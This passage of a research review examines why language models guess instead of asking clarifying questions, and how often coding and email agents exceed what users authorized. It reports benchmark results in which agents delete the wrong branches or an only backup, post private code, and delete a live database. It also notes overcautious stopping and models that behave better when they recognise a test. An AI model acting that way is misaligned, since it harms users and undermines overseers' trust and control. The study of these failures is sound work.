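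Agreement fell, but not every grounding act became rarer. Follow-up questions dropped from 20.0% of messages in the fine-tuned Mistral to 16.0% in the preference-tuned one, while acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1% and clarifying questions from 0.5% to 0.9%. A second group of models, based on Llama 7B and tuned on real people's judgements, provides better evidence that preference tuning makes grounding acts rarer. Direct preference optimization lowered their rate of grounding acts by an average of 12.1% and agreement by 42.5%. With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the drops were 7.0% and 39.0%.

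Preference tuning can't fully explain why clarifying questions are so rare. Even before that stage, only 0.5% of Mistral's messages contained one, about a sixth of the human rate.

### Why a question loses the comparison

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that preference data counts against questions because of how it is collected. Annotators usually see a conversation and rank several possible replies. They don't see what would happen after a clarifying question, so it may look unfinished beside a complete answer, even if that answer rests on a guess.

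Suppose that "improve this function" means readability with probability 0.7 and speed with probability 0.3. A response that fits the user's meaning is worth 1, and one that doesn't is worth nothing. Asking costs the user 0.15 in time and patience, but afterwards the model knows which answer to give. If $p$ is the probability of the likelier reading and $c$ is the cost of asking, then

$$V_{\text{answer}}=p=0.70\qquad\qquad V_{\text{ask}}=1-c=0.85$$

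Asking is better whenever its penalty $c$ is less than $1-p$, which is 0.30 here. If the more likely reading had a probability of 0.9, answering immediately would be worth 0.90 and the model shouldn't ask.

Now suppose a rater sees only the first reply. The answer about readability still scores 0.70 on average, because 70% of raters read the request that way, while the clarifying question scores 0 because it hasn't improved anything yet.

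Tuning can greatly magnify this gap. Suppose a model asks half the time before tuning, and these values are the reward scores, with a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1. Tuning to the exact optimum multiplies the odds of asking by $e^{(0-0.70)/0.1}$, or about 1/1,100, so the model almost never asks. If the scores reflected the whole exchange, the multiplier would be $e^{(0.85-0.70)/0.1}\approx4.5$, and the model would ask 82% of the time.

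*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of the same reversal. A simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplies code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. The other asks about the user's preferences first. A model judging helpfulness rated the first reply higher. Both replies scored zero on a reward for correct code, since one was wrong and the other contained no code. When the researchers scored the outcome after two or three more turns of conversation, the reply that asked first scored much higher.

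That is a single case, chosen by the researchers. They also compared rewards across a whole document-writing task, and rewards based on one to three turns ahead produced better documents in fewer tokens than rewards for the immediate reply. This is good evidence that judging one reply at a time limits models' performance, but it doesn't show how much this contributes to commercial models' tendency to guess rather than ask. That tendency could also come partly from labellers skipping very unclear prompts, as InstructGPT's did.

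### Three ways to reward asking

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) used supervised fine-tuning on conversations selected for useful questions. One model, the questioner, received an everyday request, such as for a book recommendation. A second model played a user with a detailed invented personality. The researchers gave this personality to GPT-4, but not to the questioner, and GPT-4 wrote an ideal response for that user. For each pairing of request and user, the researchers simulated ten conversations and kept the one that made the ideal response most probable. They fine-tuned the questioner on the conversations they kept, then repeated the process.

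After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final responses to the original model's on 72% of tasks. When other models simulated the user, the best win rates were 65% and 62%. GPT-4 had also written the ideal responses, so it may have favored a model trained to work towards them.

Two variants of the method failed. Training the model only on the questions made it keep asking and lose the ability to answer. Training it on GPT-4's ideal responses made it invent preferences the user had never mentioned, because those responses drew on a personality the model had no access to. The successful version trained the model on its own answers as well as its questions. But every training conversation contained at least one question, so the method does little to teach a model when not to ask.

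Zhang and colleagues changed the preference judgements instead. They took real Google searches to which annotators had given different answers, and treated each answer as what a different user expected. The model proposed clarifying questions and a direct answer. Simulated users replied to each question, the model then answered, and each proposal's score was the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected. Ties between a question and the direct answer went to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions. The researchers then trained the model on these rankings with direct preference optimization.

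The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, scored from 0 to 100 on how well the model's answers match what the users expected.

| Method | Model turns | Unambiguous questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, fine-tuning only | 2 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, tuned with an ordinary reward model | 2 | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
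| Always asks, tuned on simulated outcomes | 2 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask, fine-tuning only | 1.40 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 28.2 |
| Chooses whether to ask, tuned on simulated outcomes | 1.57 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

Llama 3 didn't get better at asking questions when trained with an ordinary reward model, which learns from judgements of single replies. Using simulated outcomes instead raised its score by five points. This supports the explanation that judgements of single replies don't capture the value of a question.

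But the gain on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to as much as 42.9, is suspicious because asking shouldn't help much when a question has only one reading. The simulated user knew the expected answer. The researchers threw out replies that stated it, but a reply can still contain hints, and a real person who types a factual question into a search engine usually can't give any.

The model had more trouble learning when to ask than what to ask. Tuning the version that could choose whether to ask on simulated outcomes raised its overall score by less than a point, and it asked in 57% of cases instead of 40%. In a separate check with Llama 2, the model's choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% for random choices.

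CollabLLM, the method of Wu and colleagues, extends the idea to longer tasks. For each candidate reply, a model playing the user continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward combines how well the final result meets the user's goal, a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and a model judge's score for how engaging the conversation was:

$$R = R_{\text{goal}} - \min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

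The reward for a reply is the average of $R$ over the simulated continuations, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each token. This penalty discourages the model from asking when the answer would change nothing.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the original model and with a version prompted to ask questions. In simulated tests, the share of coding problems it solved rose from 9.3% for the original model to 13.0%, and its accuracy on mathematics rose from 11.0% to 16.5%. The prompted version scored 11.0% and 12.5%. In a study with 201 people who each wrote documents with one of the three assistants, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. This study is the strongest evidence for any of the three methods because it involved real users. However, it covered only writing tasks in which people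 started with just a rough idea of what they wanted, where questions should help most.

Zhang's and Wu's teams both taught models to ask using direct preference optimization, the algorithm that had lowered Mistral's agreement with human supporters. The effect therefore depends on which replies are marked as preferred in the training data. Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, found something similar with unclear pronouns. In one example, a conversation mentions a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and the user asks, "Why can it fly?" The five models they tested tended to pick one meaning or cover everything instead of hedging or asking. They then tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,388 pairs in which the preferred reply named only the things that can fly, which substantially improved its handling of such questions. However, a preferred reply could explain both the helicopter and the owl without asking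 anything.

### Do newer models still guess?

*A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models guess rather than ask. It measured over-compliance, which means giving a substantive answer when the prompt calls for a clarifying question, a refusal or a deferral. Four models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, each received 400 underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical prompts, once with an instruction to seek clarification and once without. The models over-complied on 58.0% to 98.8% of prompts, and the instruction reduced the rate only for GPT-4.1-mini.

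The original analysis also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a cascade of refusals on ambiguous prompts, but Gupta later withdrew this finding. The prompts had run one after another in the same session, so earlier exchanges could influence later responses, and the cascade disappeared when each prompt got its own session. The revised analysis also repeated the tests three times, expanded the human checks, and used both a broad and a strict definition of over-compliance. It confirmed that over-compliance is widespread. The original percentages also came from the shared sessions, so they are less reliable than this general conclusion.

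Requests with missing details are also the hardest kind for models that use tools. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 234 tasks, such as making a booking, and seven versions of the user's messages for each. One version was clear and complete, and the others introduced a difficulty, such as contradictory demands, an impatient tone, or a missing essential detail like a time or place. Removing details lowered GPT-5.4's success rate from 44.0% to 24.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 44.9% to 28.6%. Across five proprietary models, the average fell from 42.9% to 23.5% when details were missing, but only to 38.1% when the user was impatient.

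Guessing explains only some of these failures. No model completed even 45% of the clear tasks, and the most common error was using tools in the wrong order. Yang and colleagues report that models were sometimes overconfident, changing a record before looking up what they needed, and sometimes overcautious, stopping to wait for the user to clarify. The researchers had checked that the missing details could be inferred from the context, so the models should usually have worked them out instead of asking.

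A model also has to use what the user tells it. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested this by splitting a complete request into pieces that the user reveals over several turns. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, added users who change their minds. They took standard test problems and wrote conversations leading up to them, in which the user reveals a detail, revises one, or switches from a related task. By the last turn, the user always wants the original problem solved, so the original answer key still applies.

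The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT 5.5 solved. Each kind of change occurs twice in a conversation, and the last row combines all three kinds.

| User's behavior | Mathematics | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States everything at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Reveals details gradually | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Revises details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
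| Switches tasks | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

The software test has only 50 problems, so a six-point difference is only three problems. The drop in mathematics is much more certain, and all nine models lost at least 15 points there. Part of the cause seems to be confusion about what the user currently wants. When Tack and colleagues had GPT 5.1 state the user's current intent after each turn, it was right 98% of the time after two revealed details but only 82% after two switches. Restating the full request for GPT 5.5 at every turn raised its score on database queries after a switch from 65% to 75%, still short of 80%.

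The user's turns followed a script, so a clarifying question could not have produced new information, and the study can't tell us whether models ask enough. But its results show that the 0.85 in the example above is too high, since reaching it requires the model to always act correctly on the user's reply. If the model got the final answer right only 80% of the time after asking, and never made a mistake when it answered at once, asking would be worth 0.65 and guessing would be better.

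### When a question wastes the user's time

Telling a model to ask tends to produce too many questions. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to use grounding acts where appropriate, its follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of messages, far above the human supporters' 27.9%. Its clarifying questions coincided with the supporters' slightly less often than chance would predict. The researchers add that frequent questions can lead people to disclose private information the task doesn't require.

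In Wu's study, one participant complained that the assistant prompted to be proactive "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM's users spent 15.6% less time than that assistant's users but only 10.4% less than users of the untrained model, so prompting the model to ask questions made the work about 6% slower.

Training reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM, with no further training, on ambiguous and unambiguous questions about a text. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the same model before CollabLLM training. But it directly answered only 72.3% of the unambiguous ones, down from 90.4%, and responded to the rest with a question.

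That trade is worthwhile only if enough requests are ambiguous. With the numbers from the earlier example, a useful question gains 0.15 and a needless one loses 0.15. CollabLLM asks 36.6 percentage points more often when it should and 18.1 points more often when it shouldn't, so its extra questions help overall only if at least a third of requests are ambiguous. The real share is probably lower. InstructGPT's labellers marked 8% of prompts as ambiguous, and when Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 ChatGPT conversations, it found some kind of difficulty in 22.6% of them. In open-ended writing tasks, almost every request leaves something out, which would explain why people in the user study were happy to be asked.

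The earlier example also treats a wrong guess as worthless, when a user can often correct it. If the correction costs $d$, answering at once is worth

$$V_{\text{answer}}=1-(1-p)\,d$$

With $p=0.7$ and $d=0.25$, guessing scores 0.925, compared with 0.85 for asking. Asking is better only if a correction lowers the score by more than 0.5, as it might when an agent has already changed the files. Strong models seem to handle corrections fairly well, since GPT 5.5 lost at most four points in any of Tack's tests when users revised details. A chat assistant will therefore often do better to answer the likelier reading and state its assumption in a sentence, so that a user who wanted speed can say so immediately.

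## How often do agents do more than they were asked?

Agents act through tools such as a command line or an email account. Nobody has a good figure for how often they overstep in ordinary use. Three 2026 studies tested agents on tasks that gave them a chance to overstep, and the agents did so in 0.2% to 46.3% of runs. The rate depends on the agent, how much the request left open, and what the researchers counted.

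### When a wrong guess becomes an action

When a chat assistant misreads a request, it produces text the user can ignore. A coding agent also takes actions, and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which it does so. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another service, and the surrounding software, called the harness, carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model stops. Any wrong guess about the request ends up in those actions.

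Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some messages. Nothing important is lost, yet Emily asked only for advice. Like the programmer, she used the word "suggest", but she can't undo what the agent did by ignoring its reply.

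The earlier comparison between asking and guessing shows how much this matters. If $p$ is the probability of the likelier reading, $c$ the cost of asking and $d$ the cost of putting a wrong guess right, guessing is better only when

$$p > 1-\frac{c}{d}$$

With $c=0.15$ and a mistake that is easy to correct ($d=0.25$), a model should guess whenever the more likely reading has a probability above 40%. If a wrong guess deletes the only copy of a file ($d=5$), the model should be at least 97% sure before guessing.

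Many products ask for the user's approval before the agent does anything risky, but users may stop reading the prompts. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these prompts. They also describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in a test environment when it deleted the company's live database and backups.

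### The wrong target and the extra action

Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete an old branch, a separate line of work in a code repository. If the agent deletes that branch and then three others, that is scope expansion. If it deletes the wrong branch, it guessed when it should have asked, and a more precise request would probably have prevented the mistake.

Ji and colleagues measured both mistakes on 69 infrastructure tasks, such as rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They wrote 32 versions of each request, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions differed only in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Five combinations of product and model ran the prompts without human confirmation, and programs checked what had changed.

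A run counts as "wrong target" if the agent acted on anything other than the intended object. It counts as "overscope" if the action was broader or more destructive than necessary, even on the right object. Many runs were both. The table lists these runs separately, as percentages of all runs, calculated by subtracting the published totals from each other.

| Product and model | Only the intended action | Wrong target only | Overscope only | Both | Any overstep |
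|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 1.9 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 1.2 | 11.9 | 19.1 | 32.2 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 1.9 | 14.5 | 29.9 | 46.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 2.1 | 13.9 | 11.0 | 27.0 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 23.1 | 32.6 |

The "overscope only" column is the closest measure of scope expansion, at 8% to 15% of runs. The paper's headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% is much higher because it excludes runs in which the agent took no action.

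Vague targets led to the most errors. When the prompt named the object exactly, agents did only the right thing in 67.9% of the runs where they acted. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, and agents acted on a wrong object in 75.1% of those runs. Three-quarters of the prompts leave the target at least partly uncertain, so the averages in the table depend heavily on the researchers' choice of prompts. Even when the target was exact, 31.4% of the runs with an action were overscope, though many prompts with an exact target were still vague about the action.

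Agents acted on 64.0% of prompts that described a shared or live setting, almost the same as the 65.5% for a contained setting, though they should have been far more reluctant in the shared or live ones. Overscope was most common on tasks that touch live systems, at 59.8% for deployment and traffic and 77.2% for capacity and monitoring, where a single setting can affect much more than the object the user named. Ji and colleagues accept that the minimum necessary action is debatable for a few tasks.

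### Extra actions on ordinary requests

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied routine requests that an agent can complete without overstepping. They call an action overeager if the request doesn't authorize it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads something sensitive. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the backup.

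The full test has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, covering four products and six models. Each scenario includes traps, which are specific unauthorized actions that a program can detect, and a run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one. The researchers kept a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent triggered fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. The table gives the percentage of overeager runs for the three models they tested in all four products.

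| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rate with every model. It also completed 74.8% of tasks, slightly more than the other products, so its caution doesn't seem to have made it less useful. The overeagerness rates are probably a little high, because in a sample of 50 runs, human annotators agreed with 19 of the 25 that the program flagged as overeager and found none that it had missed.

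The paper's best-known result comes from a smaller pilot, in which Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code 76 scenarios with and without a block of text headed "Scope of consent" that stated what the user had authorized. When Claude Code ran on GLM-4.6, removing the block raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of 76 scenarios). The rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

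The effect nearly disappeared in the 500 scenarios. With GLM-4.6, the rate was 14.4% when nothing stated the limits and 2.6 points lower when the prompt listed what was out of scope, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the other features they varied at the same time, and treat the pilot as an upper bound. But varying other features at random doesn't by itself shrink an average effect. The consent block may have mattered mainly in the hand-picked scenarios. The pilot's numbers were also unstable, since a repeat with MiniMax-M2.7 and no consent block gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%. Stating the limits probably helps, but is unlikely to bring the rate to zero.

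### Going beyond what the user authorized

Zhang and colleagues, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, built AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare. They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. For each case, they wrote a contract that set out the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions the user had not authorized. They then created the tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent.

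In one task, the user wants an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts the user's private code in a forum reply from the user's account. This run would still get a full score on a test of task completion.

Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, for GLM 5.3. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task. Reasoning effort made little difference, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

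In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the environment contained malicious instructions (17.6%). In another 91 pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorized action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference small enough that it may be chance. An agent that has learned to avoid harmful actions can therefore still overstep in ways that look harmless, as Emily's did.

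Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, while agents that didn't ask overstepped in 21.6%. The simulated user refused any unauthorized action an agent proposed, so asking about such an action could prevent it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area, but these adjustments don't rule out the possibility that agents asked more often on tasks where the limits were easier to notice.

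The tasks people delegate on an ordinary day are probably safer than the ones Zhang and colleagues tested, because every test task is based on a known failure and puts the agent under some pressure to repeat it. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one of them therefore doesn't follow from their results.

### Why the rates differ so much

The three studies count different things, as the table shows.

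| Study | What counts as overstepping | What the request leaves open | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Acting on a wrong object, or more broadly than necessary | Usually the target, the action or both | 27.0–46.3% |
| Qu and colleagues | An unauthorized change or sensitive read that the researchers listed in advance | The limits of a routine task | 0.2–27.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | An action that the task's contract lists as unauthorized | The limits of a task, under pressure to cross them | 10.5–26.6% |

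Ji and colleagues automatically count it as a mistake if an agent deletes the wrong one of two similar branches. The other two studies count it only if the researchers listed that deletion beforehand, so they will miss some unexpected mistakes. Ji and colleagues also report the highest rates, partly because their prompts were deliberately vague and no agent could have inferred every target correctly.

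Two further tests show how much the results depend on the choice of tasks and definitions. *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behavior in 19.51% of benign tasks, but its method searches for scenarios that bring the behavior out, so the close match with AuthorizationBench's 19.2% means little. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) counts much more mundane additions. The highest rates for any agent tested were 59.33% of coding cases for unintended changes inside existing code, and 79% of runs on system tasks for leaving unrequested test or draft files. With few exceptions, agents changed function signatures, which other code relies on, in fewer than 5% of cases. Many users would hardly notice a stray test file, so a single rate that counts stray files together with deleted databases isn't much use to someone deciding what to delegate.

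### How developers respond in practice

Records of real work avoid the problem of artificial tasks but are harder to interpret. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. The sessions come from more than 700 public code repositories and include over 229,000 user prompts.

In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3%. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a README file, a project's introductory document, and it began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

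Baumann and colleagues sort the pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports, and they don't count complaints about scope separately. The 50.2% therefore includes every kind of pushback, and scope expansion could account for a large or small part of it. Users also kept only 59.4% of the code agents wrote, but people discard code they asked for as well as code they didn't.

A language model rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, so developers usually got much of what they wanted despite the corrections. This fits the idea that guessing first and fixing later works reasonably well for code, where earlier versions are easy to restore, but much less well for a sent email. The 87.5% figure is probably too high, because the data doesn't include sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely. The developers are also early adopters of a logging tool, and about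 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes it.

### OpenAI's own measurements

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as much better at staying within scope. The announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it was authorized to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in production, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

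The company based this test on an incident two months earlier. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Both percentages come from OpenAI, which also designed the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate depends heavily on the test used, since the model overstepped in only about 15% of its runs on AuthorizationBench. A score of 0% also doesn't establish that the true rate is zero, because an agent that oversteps on 3% of tasks has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 tasks without overstepping.

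OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. This category is broader than overstepping, but the result suggests a real improvement, with some failures remaining.

OpenAI added to its own caveats six days after the release, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the full report on the model's safety. OpenAI now states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also tells readers to consider the remaining failures and the evidence on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is in a test. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test could get a perfect score and still overstep in real use.

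Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. If that report is right, one version's perfect score was a poor predictor of the next version's behavior, and OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to hold back a product.

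### How much of this comes from preference tuning?

No study has isolated the effect of preference tuning on overstepping. The tests above compared finished products, so they are better evidence about the software around the model than about its training.

Permission design has the strongest evidence as an explanation for why rates of overeager behavior differ. Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. The model was the same, so its training can't explain the gap. Qu and colleagues attribute it to whether the product stops to ask, but the products also differ in their system prompts and tools, so the comparison doesn't prove this. On AuthorizationBench, rates varied only from 18.1% to 19.7% across harnesses. The two results may be compatible, because Zhang and colleagues made the simulated user available in every harness and blocked none of the unauthorized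 actions, which left less for permission design to change.

Instructions in the product or the prompt seem to help less. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that arrange care on behalf of patients and gave them a written guide on when they need consent. On average, agents broke a permission rule in 29% of the runs where they read the guide, compared with 39% of the runs where they didn't. The guide's own effect could be smaller than this gap, because agents may have been more likely to read it in runs where they were already more careful.

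Encouraging an agent to ask questions doesn't always keep it from overstepping. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question in 31.8% of its runs in OpenAI's Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking more convenient. Yet the model overstepped about equally often in both (32.6% and 32.2%).

Agents may do more than they were asked because training rewards them for completing tasks. Suppose that an agent passes a set of programming tests 60% of the time when it edits only the file it was asked to fix, and 65% of the time when it also edits neighboring files. A reward that depends only on the tests will favor the extra edits, because it doesn't penalize them. Ji and colleagues attribute agents' bias toward action to rewards of this kind, but they didn't test the explanation.

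The indirect evidence on whether rewarding completion leads agents to overstep is mixed. In *BABA-Bench*, runs that achieved every required outcome but broke a rule took 80 steps, compared with 56 for runs that broke none. Agents evidently weren't breaking rules to save effort, but a reward for completion could encourage extra work as easily as shortcuts. On AuthorizationBench, the combinations that completed more tasks didn't overstep more often. That counts slightly against the explanation, but three of the four models completed about 95% of tasks, so there was little variation to compare.

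Preference tuning could have a similar effect if raters prefer the agent that reports having done more, as they often prefer longer answers. It could also have the opposite effect, since a rater who sees that an agent has deleted a file is likely to rate it lower. The effect would depend largely on whether raters see everything the agent did or only its final summary.

Different models behave differently in the same product, so training must matter somewhat. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 was overeager more than twice as often as MiniMax-M2.7. In OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. But any stage of training could have produced these differences. OpenAI's improvement doesn't show which stage was responsible either, because OpenAI credits changes ranging from the pretraining data to how responses were graded during reinforcement learning.

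A controlled experiment would tune two copies of one model, one on people's preferences between responses and the other on rewards for completing tasks, as judged by automatic tests. Both copies and the original would then attempt the same tasks in the same harness, with the same permissions. If either kind of tuning causes overstepping, the copy tuned that way should overstep more often than the original.

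## How do deployed assistants differ in reading a request?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish developer guides that describe how particular versions of their models tend to treat a request. Judging by these guides, two versions from one company can differ as much as models from rival companies. For instance, Anthropic calls Claude Opus 4.8 literal but warns that the next version, Claude Opus 5, can do more than the user asked.

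The guides are better evidence of which behaviors exist than of how common they are. They are meant to help customers adjust a model, so they concentrate on troublesome behaviors and rarely give rates. The companies are also selling the models, so their admissions of faults are more believable than their praise. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic lists staying in scope among that model's strengths in business work, but later warns that the model occasionally drafts an unwanted email or makes backup branches in a code repository.

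### Literal models and models that infer

Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* tells users to expect a model that takes their instructions more literally. According to *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the next version doesn't carry an instruction over from one item to the next or infer requests the user never made. If a user asks for a certain format in the first section of a document, the model may leave the other sections alone. This is most noticeable when the effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks and works on a task, is low. *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes a smaller model in nearly the same words, and Anthropic regards the literalness as useful in automated systems that need predictable output.

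A model that follows instructions more literally can appear less capable. Suppose a program has 20 bugs, six of them severe, and a developer asks a model to report only high-severity issues. An older model reports 15 of the bugs, severe or not, along with five false alarms. Its recall (the share of real bugs it reported) and its precision (the share of its reports that were real bugs) are both 75%. A more literal model finds 18 bugs but reports only the six severe ones. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 30%, even though it found more bugs and followed the instruction better.

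Anthropic warns developers about this effect in Opus 4.8 and suggests asking the model to report every bug with an estimated severity, then filtering the list.

Microsoft, which builds its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models, describes a change in the opposite direction. In *Understand model changes in GPT 5.1+*, it calls GPT-5.0 "literal-first" and GPT-5.1 "intent-first". GPT-5.0 generally followed steps and formats as written and avoided filling in missing information. GPT-5.1 infers missing steps and plans its own approach when the goal is clear but the method isn't. But it may also reorder steps, invent new ones, or merge two tasks, such as extracting figures and summarizing them. For agents that depended on the old behavior, Microsoft suggests temporarily adding a header to the instructions to get a more literal reading.

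Microsoft also reports that GPT-5.1 follows precise and complete instructions more closely than GPT-5.0 did. The two claims are compatible if GPT-5.1 makes inferences mainly where instructions leave something out. It would then follow instructions more closely than GPT-5.0 in tests with complete instructions, but interpret them more freely in tests where the instructions have gaps.

OpenAI's advice for later models also relies on inference. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends stating the outcome, the constraints and what counts as success, then letting the model choose the method. Detailed steps written for older models can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. OpenAI also advises developers to keep words like "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions.

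Giving a reason helps a model infer what a user wants. Anthropic compares a bare instruction never to use ellipses with one that explains that software will read the text aloud and can't pronounce them. A model could work out from the explanation that it should also avoid other unpronounceable symbols.

### Asking more, adding more

In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification when the answer could change the result. Sometimes this makes it stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on.

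Astra may also pause because of instructions in files it can read, not only out of its own caution. OpenAI notes that Astra is more sensitive to such instructions than earlier models. The files include AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions for coding agents, and skills, which are reusable instructions for particular kinds of task. For example, a vague rule about approvals in an old skill file may make Astra stop to ask. OpenAI suggests telling the model to name the file and quote the instruction whenever this happens.

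According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the model sometimes asks permission for a step the request already covered. But when a user asks for an open-ended feature, it may also repair nearby code, extend behavior the user never mentioned, or add more test files than the change needs. Anthropic supplies an instruction against such extras and reports that it reduced them substantially with no measurable change in task success, but gives no figures.

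The same model can both take instructions literally and expand the scope of a task. In *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic warns that the model may add steps or apply its own judgement about what the task should be, and that it may take "only report high-severity issues" literally. A single scale from literal to liberal can't describe such a model, so the table below has four columns for behavior. It draws on documentation available by November 2026 and lists each company's models roughly by age. An empty cell doesn't mean that a model never behaves that way.

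| Model | Described by | Literal reading | Inferring intent | Asking | Adding work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.0 | Microsoft | Follows steps and formats as written | Avoids filling in missing information | | |
| GPT-5.1 | Microsoft | Follows complete instructions closely | Fills gaps and changes the plan | More likely to ask about unclear requests | May invent steps |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | | Works best with a stated outcome and a free choice of method | | |
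| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Follows instructions better, including those in files | Fills routine gaps from context | Asks more often than earlier models | May test small changes too broadly |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | | | May take risky actions without confirming | Tends to add files and needless abstractions |
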